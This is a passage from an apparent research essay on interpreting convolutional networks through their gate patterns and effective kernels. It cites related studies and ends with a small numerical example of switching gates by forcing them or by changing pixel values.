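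A first step would be to collect the image patches to which the feature map responds, compute their effective kernels and group similar kernels. Grouping by kernel has an advantage over grouping by slope pattern, because some gates can switch without changing the kernel. In related work on small networks, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to reveal a network's functional modules by finding as few distinct gate patterns as possible across a data set. One of its models has two pathways, one active only for positive examples and the other only for negative examples.

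Some evidence suggests that large networks contain such groups. Göring and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that pushed the signs for images of the same class apart. In one network that reads house numbers, accuracy reached 97% on the training images but fell to about 40% on new images. They conclude that networks need similar signs within a class to generalise, although they concede that the penalty may have affected other properties too. The experiment concerns whole networks and classes, so it doesn't show how many groups a single feature map would need.

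The next task is to find the gates that differ between the groups and explain them with their own kernels. Explaining deeper gates requires working back through the layers.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh's 2021 paper avoids this difficulty by using a separate network without activations to compute the values that determine the gates. This network's layers collapse into one, so every gate has a single fixed kernel for all images, which leaves much less to explain. The design reduces accuracy considerably, although versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-110 that used it kept at least 83.8% of the ordinary networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

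Finally, one would test the account by switching the gates that supposedly select each group, though the result depends on how one switches them. In the two-layer example with the original image, forcing the middle gate open lets the value −1 through, and the first output falls from 2 to 0. Lowering the third pixel to 0 instead opens the same gate with a value of 1, and the output rises to 4. Forcing a gate shows how later layers use it, but it can create a combination of values that no image produces. Changing the pixels avoids this, but the change also reaches the output by other routes. For example, raising the second pixel from 1 to 2.5 also opens the gate, but the output falls to 1.5 because the first layer's first value drops from 2 to 0.5.
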